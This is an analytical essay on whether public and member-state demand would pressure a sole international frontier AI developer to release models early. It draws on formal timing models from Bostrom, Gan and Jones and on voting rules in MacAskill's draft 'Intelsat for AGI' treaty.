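# Public and government demand as pressure to release AI when a developer has no rivals

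## Why a developer without rivals might still hurry

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build it and compete for customers and for the lead. Many people who worry about advanced AI think this competition pushes developers to move faster than they can make their systems safe. One proposed remedy is for a single body to do all frontier development, with governments forbidding it everywhere else. In a joint project, several governments own or oversee that body, and those that help fund and govern it are its member states. A "sole developer" is any body, public or private, that alone builds the most capable AI, with no competitor able to offer an equivalent.

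The main advantage of a sole developer is that, with nobody close behind, it would have time to slow down or stop when its systems began to look dangerous. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a research note Forethought published in January 2026. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Among the goals he lists for a joint project to build it, at least a short-term monopoly comes second, after political feasibility. The monopoly would give the developer "breathing space" during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Even the ability to pause for a few months at a time, he writes, "could be hugely valuable". To get far enough ahead to go slowly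 later, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result.

This argument is about what a sole developer could do, and it leaves open whether the developer would use the time. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that a larger lead allows a longer pause, but point out that teams inside one project might race each other, and that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down, however far ahead it was. Both doubts concern remaining forms of competition, but pressure to hurry could also come from people who aren't competing with the developer and simply want what it makes.

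### Rivalry pressure and demand pressure

Rivalry pressure comes from fear of being overtaken by a competitor, while demand pressure comes from those who want the benefits of AI. The two are hard to tell apart in an ordinary market, because a company whose customers ask for a better model also knows that a competitor will supply it if the company does not. A developer without competitors would still face demand from its customers.

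Public and government demand could set a deadline even without rivals, as a hypothetical case shows. Ten governments found a joint project and ban frontier training elsewhere. In March the project finishes a model, and its safety team asks for eighteen months to study a fault that appears in long tasks. No other developer is within years of matching the model. But the member governments vote in January on the next five years of funding, three finance ministers have already budgeted for revenue from the model, and a patients' group has learned that it proposed a promising treatment for a fatal disease. The director therefore has ten months before the vote, which is too little time to complete the study.

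How much such a deadline matters depends on how much safety the lost time would have bought. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a way to think about it. The paper models a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research longer to accumulate, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe along the way. A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month cuts the total hazard by enough, and Gan calls the required cut the lab's hurdle. For N competing labs it is

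Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate (plain impatience), κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs and Gan's chosen values the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience supplies 0.25 points of that. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5.

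With only one lab (N = 1), every term except r disappears, and the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule that binds every lab. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If these numbers are even roughly right, they are a strong argument for removing rivals.

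However, the model deliberately leaves out customers, counting neither the labs' revenue from services nor the public's gains. So the 69 months apply to a developer under no outside pressure. Suppose demand adds a penalty for each month of delay, which means a larger r in the formula. Nobody knows how large r would be, but if it tripled to 0.75 percent, a sole developer would face the hurdle that Gan computes for three labs with no contest between them. It would finish in 55 months with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, which is still much better than the race. If r were 8.3 percent, the sole developer would go exactly as fast as the three racing labs.

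A fixed deadline does more damage than mild general impatience. When Gan allows the common rule to delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. The limit eliminates well over half of the improvement. Gan does not say where such a limit would come from, but a funding vote or an election could impose one even if the developer had no rivals.

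A longer delay would therefore be harder to sustain. The delay of a few months in MacAskill's proposal might end before many people outside the project noticed it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to put off superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay that long would have to survive several elections in every member state.

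It also matters whether the developer is delaying development, which is building a more capable model, or release, which is making a trained model available to users outside the developer. Gan's labs hurry development. Customers mostly press for release, since they can use only what is on offer, although someone waiting for a cure that no existing model can find also has reason to want faster development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds that under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer following that advice would have a finished system while the public waited for it, and demand for release would probably be strongest then. One compromise is staged access, in which selected users get the model first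 and others get it later or never.

### Who would press for speed

Member states have the most direct means of pressing for release, because they vote and pay. MacAskill's plan copies Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that AGI is likely to serve mainly commercial purposes, so the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN fit poorly. A commercial project has investors who expect a return and customers who expect a service. In MacAskill's draft treaty, the investors also vote on matters including when to deploy. A government could therefore vote for earlier deployment if it found delay expensive, or vote to hold up release if it found the prospect frightening.

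Citizens and firms may have less influence over a sole developer than they have over AI companies now. Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note gives the best reason to doubt that demand would put much pressure on such a developer. Competition drives companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project lacks that incentive, so Hadshar and Davidson expect the rest of the world to get less access to advanced AI. On this view, the developer could ignore people even if they badly wanted the model. That seems right about people as customers, but they can also complain to their governments, which own the project if it is a joint one. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a way to partly fix poor access: let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. Those companies would then have a commercial interest in the next release and would presumably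 lobby for it.

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that many people would keep asking for an AI system even if they knew it was dangerous. In one of her examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. They believe that handing resources to such systems is slowly disempowering humanity, and this bothers them. But the saving is large, and one purchase adds very little harm, nearly all of which falls on other people. Grace treats "others will do it anyway" as a separate reason, so the first holds even where no rival exists. The first reason also applies to developers. In another example, someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a record-sized model is the dangerous one, and must choose between deploying it and cancelling the project, which would badly damage their career.

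The developer's own leaders may also want to hurry for the sake of people whom delay would harm. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about five million a month, from disease, ageing and other causes while the world goes without superintelligence. A leader who believed that AI would soon prevent a large share of those deaths would find any delay hard to accept. Bostrom adds that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people whose lives are already comfortable. He concedes that people's stated preferences may not follow this pattern, since an old person may care more about a grandchild's safety than about living a few more years.

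Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the same concern in personal terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later, and that he feels the urgency himself. He nevertheless argues for slowing down, which shows that a leader can feel this urgency strongly and still choose some delay. He says that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits. The first reason would not apply if one developer had a monopoly, but the second still would.

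### What makes a lost benefit visible

A foregone benefit is a gain that people would have had if a technology had been released earlier. Such losses are easy to overlook. If a drug arrives two years late, some patients die who would have lived, but their families often won't know that it could have saved them. Businesses that would have started and discoveries that scientists would have made are also easy to miss. These losses create political pressure only if someone notices them and finds someone to blame. Four circumstances seem likely to help people do both.

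One reason is that the sufferers have names. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, found that laboratory subjects were more willing to compensate people who had lost money when the losers had already been chosen than when they were about to be, even though the subjects learned nothing personal about them. If that carries over to politics, the victims of delay start at a disadvantage, because nobody can say in advance who they will be. The wider research on named victims has since become less secure. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different well-known experiment, on whether people give more to a single identified victim, with 2,003 American participants, and found no support for the effect. Names may still matter because a patient with a diagnosis can join an organisation and testify to a legislature, which a statistical victim cannot do.

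A developer without rivals might also hurry when people know it has a finished system. People can doubt the benefits of a system that hasn't been built, because those benefits are only forecasts. Once the system exists, delaying its release is a decision that particular people are making, as when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release.

People also notice a benefit when a neighbour already has it. The neighbour's experience shows that it works and that someone could have released it to them too. A sole developer has no competitor to supply the neighbour, but staged access has the same effect because it gives the model to one hospital, firm or country and not to the next. This creates some rivalry between users instead of developers. A government that sees a neighbouring country's industry pulling ahead by using the developer's model may press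 for access as hard as a company chasing a competitor.

People can most easily picture losing an AI system they already use, because they remember what they recently did with it. A sole developer that withdrew a model after finding a fault would face complaints about this loss immediately, but it would avoid them if it only postponed its next model.

If these four factors account for most political pressure, that pressure will follow the size of the benefit only loosely. Withdrawing a convenient writing tool could cause more trouble than a long delay to an undiscovered cure, even though the delay is a far greater loss.

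### What the evidence can isolate

Frontier AI has no sole developer, so nobody can observe one under pressure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For that reason, he calls Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial". When a company in this position releases something early, both its customers and its competitors have been pushing it, and nobody can tell from the release date alone which of them mattered.

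Experiments can also leave out the case of a developer without rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money at once, but added to a private risk. Groups differed only in the maximum level of that risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The paper attributes unsafe choices partly to fear of falling behind. Because every participant had an opponent, the experiment provides evidence about pressure from rivals but not about how the same people would have behaved alone.

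Nearly every comparable case contains some rival, so evidence is more useful the better it separates the rival's influence from everyone else's. Formal models can assume there is no rival, but they must also assume what people want. Draft treaties and founding documents record what members would receive, and surveys record what citizens say they would like. Episodes in which people lost an AI system, or could not get one, come closer to showing how people behave. Some are natural experiments, in which events outside researchers' control change conditions for some people and not others. Outside AI, evidence comes from drug regulators, which are gatekeepers whose permission a product needs before anyone may use it, and from large public programmes, some of which hurried with no apparent competitor while others waited.

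## Formal models of how long a sole decision-maker should wait

Philosophers and economists have built several formal models in which a single planner decides how long to delay advanced AI, weighing what people lose through delay against the catastrophes that delay could prevent. The results show how much reason to hurry a developer would still have if it had no competitors and cared only about people's welfare.

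Bostrom's working paper counts only people alive today, a standpoint philosophers call person-affecting. Bostrom prefers to compare developing AI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The operation may kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal anyway, and waiting for a better surgeon uses up the time that is left.

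### Whether to launch at all

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). A failed launch kills everyone immediately. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

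If the probability of failure is x, launching gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0)

The yearly chance of dying is m, the quality of life is q, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after launch. If the chance of dying stays constant, life expectancy is 1/m years, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400.

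The 97 percent threshold depends on medicine nearly abolishing death from ageing. If people gained only 20 years, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about a third. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the threshold would be two thirds.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity would pass the test if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Most people would presumably refuse such a launch, so they must care about more than average life expectancy.

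### Choosing a date

In practice a planner can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's timing model assumes that the risk of catastrophe, p, shrinks at a constant continuous rate g while people wait. A g of 0.2 means a fall of about 18 percent a year. The model also assumes that all the danger comes at the moment of launch, so a finished system kept in the laboratory harms nobody.

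The planner should wait as long as a little more time gains more than it costs. Over a year of waiting, a fraction m0 of people die, and each loses the (1 − p)/m1 years that a launch would have given them on average. In return, the risk falls by gp, which is worth gp/m1 years of life, and people live through the year itself, which is worth 1. The gains and the loss are equal when

gp/m1 + 1 = m0(1 − p)/m1

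and solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1)/(g + m0)

If the risk is already below this level, the planner launches at once. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not change the level of risk at which the planner launches.

In Bostrom's results, a planner who starts at 50 percent risk should wait 9.4 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. If safety work halves the risk each year, the wait is only 3.9 years because the risk soon becomes low. If it cuts the risk by just 1 percent a year, the planner should launch immediately, since waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur during the delay. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but still useful.

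The first of three considerations Bostrom then adds is a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future. This lengthens the wait, because most of the years gained from a successful launch are centuries away, while the danger of dying in a failed launch is close. Impatience had the opposite effect in Gan's model of racing labs. Discounting can also shorten the wait in Bostrom's model if life after launch would be much better than life now, because an impatient person wants that better life soon. A government that wants quick results will therefore press for speed only if it expects some of the benefits to arrive quickly.

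The other two additions are a better life after launch and aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, which suggests that additional years matter less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics. The table shows the best wait when safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

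| Assumption | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits differ by a few years from row to row, but the planner always accepts a large risk. With all four assumptions and a starting risk of 50 percent, the planner launches when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21 percent.

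### Two member states that want different dates

Under the formula, governments could also agree about the danger but disagree about timing. In a hypothetical example that is not from Bostrom's paper, two member states of a joint project both believe that the risk is 30 percent today and falls at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year. Both expect a successful launch to give people 1,400 years of life. People have an average of 40 years left in the younger country and 20 in the older one.

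For the younger country, m0 is 0.025 and m1 is about 0.0007, so the right time to launch is when the risk falls to 0.0243/0.225, or 11 percent. Falling that far from 30 percent takes about 5 years. For the older country, m0 is 0.05, so the right risk level is 0.0493/0.25, or 20 percent, and the wait is about 2 years. The table gives the expected average remaining years of life in each country for three launch dates.

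| Launch date | Younger country | Older country |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 980 | 980 |
| In 2 years | 1,066 | 1,014 |
| In 5 years | 1,104 | 974 |

The older country would rather launch today, at a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, than wait until the date the younger country prefers. It would have a sincere reason to press for speed even though no rival was near and it trusted the safety team completely. The project's voting rules would determine which country's preference prevailed.

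The example illustrates with numbers Bostrom's point that people who are old or sick should prefer an earlier launch, other things equal. It also exaggerates the likely gap between real countries. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest nations, but Bostrom notes that the gap in remaining years is much narrower because poor countries have younger populations. Remaining years vary far more among people within a country because of differences in age and health. If a government gave extra weight to its worst-off citizens, as many theories of social welfare recommend, the best launch date for the whole country would probably be earlier.

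Concern for their grandchildren gives old people a reason to want a later launch, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research may go faster when researchers can study the finished system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones. Bostrom therefore also tries a model with several phases. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first three and a half months, 25 percent for the following year, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. The risk nearly halves in the first 16 months.

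The best pause is now usually short. If AGI were available today and the slower of the two middle rates applied, a planner facing a 5 percent risk should wait three and a half months. At 20 or 50 percent the best wait is 16 months, and at 80 percent or more it is just over six years. All of these pauses end exactly when a phase of faster progress ends, so their lengths mostly reflect Bostrom's assumption about how long those phases would last, which nobody has measured.

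A sole developer could choose when to build AGI as well as how long to hold it back. If AGI would normally arrive in five years and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months. Building it immediately is impossible in practice, but the result shows that a developer that cared only about people alive today would have reason to build faster, even without customer demand.

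This reasoning holds only if the pause happens when it is due. Bostrom also models safety tests that a dangerous system tends to fail and a fairly safe one tends to pass. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly, rather than fix a date in advance. Testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to change the date in response. A government that had already announced the date would give up much of that value.

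Medical progress during the wait makes delay less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years without AGI, a launch 50 years from now might make sense, since most people could expect to live to see it. A developer could try to bring this about by releasing safer medical tools first. But in Bostrom's model with several phases, sharply lower mortality makes the best pauses only somewhat longer, because most of the safety progress comes early and discounting still favors an earlier launch.

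### How a pause could backfire

All these results assume a planner who can freely choose a date. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several depend on rivals: development might move to less careful countries, signatories to a treaty might cheat, or the push for a pause might convince governments that AI is worth racing for. An effective monopoly would avoid most of these problems.

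Other risks of a pause would remain. A pause that came too early might seem pointless afterwards, making people less willing to accept another when it mattered. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance more abruptly once it ended. A pause could also cause a recession, and a poorer, more pessimistic public might start fighting over resources. It would prolong the dangers of existing AI systems that a more advanced one could help control. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful state apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism.

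Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, and this danger is greater without rivals. A leading company that pauses must resume when a competitor catches up. An international body has no such limit, and its leaders might postpone the launch each time it came due. They might also be healthy people with decades to live, for whom a long wait is sensible, and so might their successors. In that case, pressure from patients and the old would help to correct a bias towards delay.

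### Models that give more weight to caution

The case for speed looks weaker when the main benefit of AI is money. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, a figure Jones made up for illustration. The AI does not get safer with time, so the society only has to decide when to switch it off.

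Whether another year of AI is worth the danger depends on how much people value their lives compared with their spending. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

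How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. Under log utility, a common assumption, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another standard assumption, a risk aversion of 2, additional consumption loses its value faster, and society should stop after 4.5 years. People would then be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit falls to 5, which Americans have already passed, so they should switch the AI off immediately under either assumption.

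Jones finds one exception, which is when AI also reduces mortality. People are then trading one chance of dying for another, and the benefit does not fade as they get richer, so large risks can be worth taking. This result is closer to Bostrom's. A finance minister who wants growth therefore has a much weaker case for haste than a patient who wants a cure, unless the country is poor.

People with little to spend gain more from growth, so they would accept more risk. For a country with half the American level of consumption and a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives a ratio of only 2.5. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, its people would want to run the AI for more than five years and accept about a 10 percent chance of extinction, while the average American would want it off today. Rich and poor member states could therefore disagree as sharply as young and old ones.

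Uncertainty about harm can justify delay too. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the adoption of a new technology while society is still learning about its harms. According to Jones's summary, delaying adoption can be best when those harms are partly irreversible.

In a hypothetical case, a system would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year but has a 20 percent chance of causing permanent damage worth $200 billion. One year of study would show whether it would cause the damage. Releasing the system now gains $10 billion but adds an expected loss of $40 billion, so waiting is better. If the government could withdraw the system and repair the damage for $20 billion, the expected loss would be only $4 billion, and releasing the system and learning from its use would be better.

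Delay can also cause irreversible losses, since a patient who dies while waiting cannot benefit from a later release. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only when learning could prevent more permanent harm than people suffer in the meantime.

These models do not track what customers lose while a developer concentrates on safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tracks this loss by modeling a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. A regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe and promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. The lab first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late can keep to that path with an eighth of its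 computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, but they lose all of it in the first two years. A minister facing an election in two years would therefore see the whole loss and none of the recovery. The loss is smaller if safety research is more productive. At the productivity that Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years.

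The 12-month limit in Gan's paper represents the time a rival would need to catch up. A sole developer would not face that limit and could make up for weak safety research by taking more time. By Gan's arithmetic, keeping both promises requires safety research to be at least 57 percent as productive as the fitted value. The same calculation gives 41 percent if the project can be 24 months late. Public demand could remove that extra time by creating another deadline.

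The AI Futures Project itself wants a far longer wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes for the group that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. The group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. It also forecasts that requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by only about 3.5 to 5 months.

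This position differs from Bostrom's partly in its goal. Bostrom's planner launches once another year of waiting would lose more life than it saves, while the AI Futures Project wants to wait until the danger is very small. Even if both sides agree on everything else, this can lead to very different waiting times. Suppose the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. In Bostrom's basic model, the planner launches after 13.8 years, with the risk at about 19 percent. Reaching 1 percent would take about 42 years. If safety work halved the risk every year, the planner would launch after 4.6 years and the risk would reach 1 percent after 6.3, a much smaller gap. The size of the disagreement therefore also depends on how fast safety research can go, which is unknown.

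### Future generations and consent

The argument that delay leads to deaths is strongest when only living people count, because a later launch cannot help those who die before it. But Bostrom (2003) reached almost the opposite conclusion in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, which counted everyone who might ever live. He calculated that reducing the risk of human extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The universe will last for billions of years, so a late start would lose far less of the possible future than extinction would. He acknowledged that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed.

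Even limited concern for future people lengthens the wait considerably. If the younger country in the example above were willing to give up a tenth of its citizens' expected lifespan for later generations, it could wait about 13 years instead of 5, and the risk at launch would fall from 11 percent to about 2 percent.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving these people out. Bostrom says plainly that his paper covers only one moral perspective, but Häggström considers this a way to avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions. He also doubts that the calculations describe what living people want. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 percent and find the question bizarre. Overruling them on the grounds that they misunderstand their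 own interests would be paternalistic.

Häggström's third objection is that most of humanity would have no say in a launch, whereas a patient chooses whether to have surgery. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks may be too strict. He asks instead for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

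Bostrom has answered similar objections from readers. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it overall, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that it is useful to study the parts separately. On consent, he replies that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who ought to make it, as a doctor's estimates inform a patient. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's worry that powerful people might act on the result without asking anyone.

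Bostrom also defends the focus on living people as closer to how politics works. Governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future, and often leave later generations with debts. One critic pointed out that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and write nuclear waste rules to cover centuries. Governments do give some weight to future people, and the critic agreed that it is less than they give to the living. But as the example of the younger country shows, even a modest weight could justify a much longer wait.

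### What a planner wants and what people demand

These models can be used to calculate what a planner should want under given assumptions, but not to predict what voters or ministers will demand. The older country in the example has good reason to press for a launch within two years, but its citizens would do so only if they believed that AI could save them and knew that someone was holding it back. They might instead fear AI and ask for a longer delay than the calculation supports, as Häggström expects. A minister might care less about either outcome than about having something to announce before an election. What people say they want when asked is a separate question.

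## What plans for joint projects promise their members

A government that joins a joint project contributes money and often gives up the right to let anyone on its territory build frontier AI independently. The founding agreement sets out what the government gets in return. No government has signed such an agreement for frontier AI, but researchers have drafted several plans, and each would give members claims on the developer from its first day. The researchers chose the benefits to make membership attractive, so the plans are better evidence of what experts think governments want than of how governments would behave.

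### Why the plans offer benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the reasons for sharing AI's benefits into three. Sharing could help the economies of poorer countries grow, when nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. It could help those countries develop their own AI instead of depending on foreign systems. It could also benefit the countries that lead in AI, which can trade access for cooperation.

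Trading access for cooperation matters most to a sole developer, because its monopoly lasts only while other countries agree not to compete. A country that expects a share of the gains has less reason to start a risky programme of its own. Dennis and colleagues point out that this works only if the country believes the promise. If it plans around the benefits and the provider then withdraws them, it may end up more vulnerable than before. To that country, a long safety delay could look like a broken promise, even if the developer had good reasons for it.

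Governments already make offers of this kind. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits as one of its three basic principles and includes help for poorer countries with infrastructure and access to AI products. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. Trump administration officials have promoted American AI abroad as a way to limit adversaries' influence in emerging markets. Even so, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits.

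Rivalry explains some of these offers, since the United States and China each want other countries to adopt their technology and support their policies. A sole developer might therefore offer less, even if other countries wanted access just as much.

Governments also ask for caution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all began to regulate frontier AI, largely because they feared that future systems would help people make cyberweapons or biological weapons. President Trump revoked the main American executive order on AI in January 2025, which shows how quickly an election can change a government's position. A member state might want wide access under one leader and tight control under the next, or it might want both at once.

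### What "Intelsat for AGI" offers

MacAskill's Forethought note on a joint project he calls "Intelsat for AGI" includes a draft treaty in plain English, though he expects many of the details to be wrong. Nine countries would found the project: five that already share intelligence with one another (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four included because they are essential to the supply of advanced computer chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries and very large companies could buy in later.

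Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy advanced chips, and member governments would also get votes. A country outside the project could still benefit if it was "in good standing", meaning that it had not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Countries in good standing would together own 10 percent of the project, half of it divided equally and half according to population. They would also get:

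- cheap but restricted access to some models over the internet
- permission to trade in AI products
- a fair share of newly valuable resources
- a commitment that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty

Any other country would lose all AI-related trade.

Most of these benefits, including chips, trading rights and promises about sovereignty, would be valuable even if the project released no new model. Access covers only the models that the project chooses to open, and the treaty sets no date for opening them. A government could complain that it had hoped for earlier access, but a delay would not break any clause of the treaty.

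Profits give members a more direct reason to hurry. MacAskill notes that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Suppose members invest that much and could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. A year without revenue would then cost them $40 billion, of which the American government would bear about $23 billion. That is a large sum, but as a rate it is about a third of a percent a month, which is ordinary impatience and close to the 0.25 percent that Gan assumes for a lab without rivals. If members expected profits worth several times their investment, they would lose more dollars by waiting, but the monthly rate would be the same. Ownership would speed up the project much more only if ministers were far less patient than investors, as they might be before an election.

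The treaty is interim and sets one deadline, which requires members to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A government that expected to lose influence under the new agreement would have a reason to settle important questions beforehand, possibly including which models to release.

### Who could force or block a release

MacAskill counts both deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as major decisions. His main proposal requires a major decision to win two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The treaty text in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, which greatly changes who controls a release.

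Votes are based on ownership. The United States holds 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders together hold 15 percent. Countries in good standing hold 10 percent, and newcomers can buy the remaining 23 percent. The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of just under 2 percent each. "Non-founders" means the countries in good standing and the newcomers, whose shares total 33 percent.

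| Coalition | Votes | Can release under the main proposal | Can release under the treaty text | Can block under the main proposal | Can block under the treaty text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| All nine founders | 67% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
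| Any four founders other than the United States | 7.5% | No | No | Yes | No |
| All non-founders | 33% | No | No | No | No |

Anyone who wants a model released must first persuade the United States, which can block any release. Under the main proposal, the United States must then persuade at least five of the eight other founders. Any four of those eight can block the release, even though together they hold only 7.5 percent of the votes. If the non-founders also oppose the release, a single founder can block it, because the nine founders' combined votes exceed the two-thirds threshold by only a third of a percentage point.

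The treaty text makes release much easier. The United States needs fewer than 15 extra points, all of which could come from the non-founders' 33. If South Korea, Japan and the other smaller founders wanted another year of safety tests while dozens of poorer countries wanted the model now, the poorer countries could give the United States the votes to release it over every other founder's objections.

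The result also depends on which shares carry votes. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote with them, and MacAskill does not list votes among the benefits for countries outside the project. If members counted only the votes that someone could cast, the United States might have two-thirds by itself, and the treaty text would then allow it to release a model whenever it liked. Before newcomers bought any of their 23 percent, it would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. MacAskill writes that the United States gets 52 percent of votes, so he probably intends the count used in the table.

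The main proposal also includes technical safeguards against a government that ignores the vote. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require agreement from six of the nine. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

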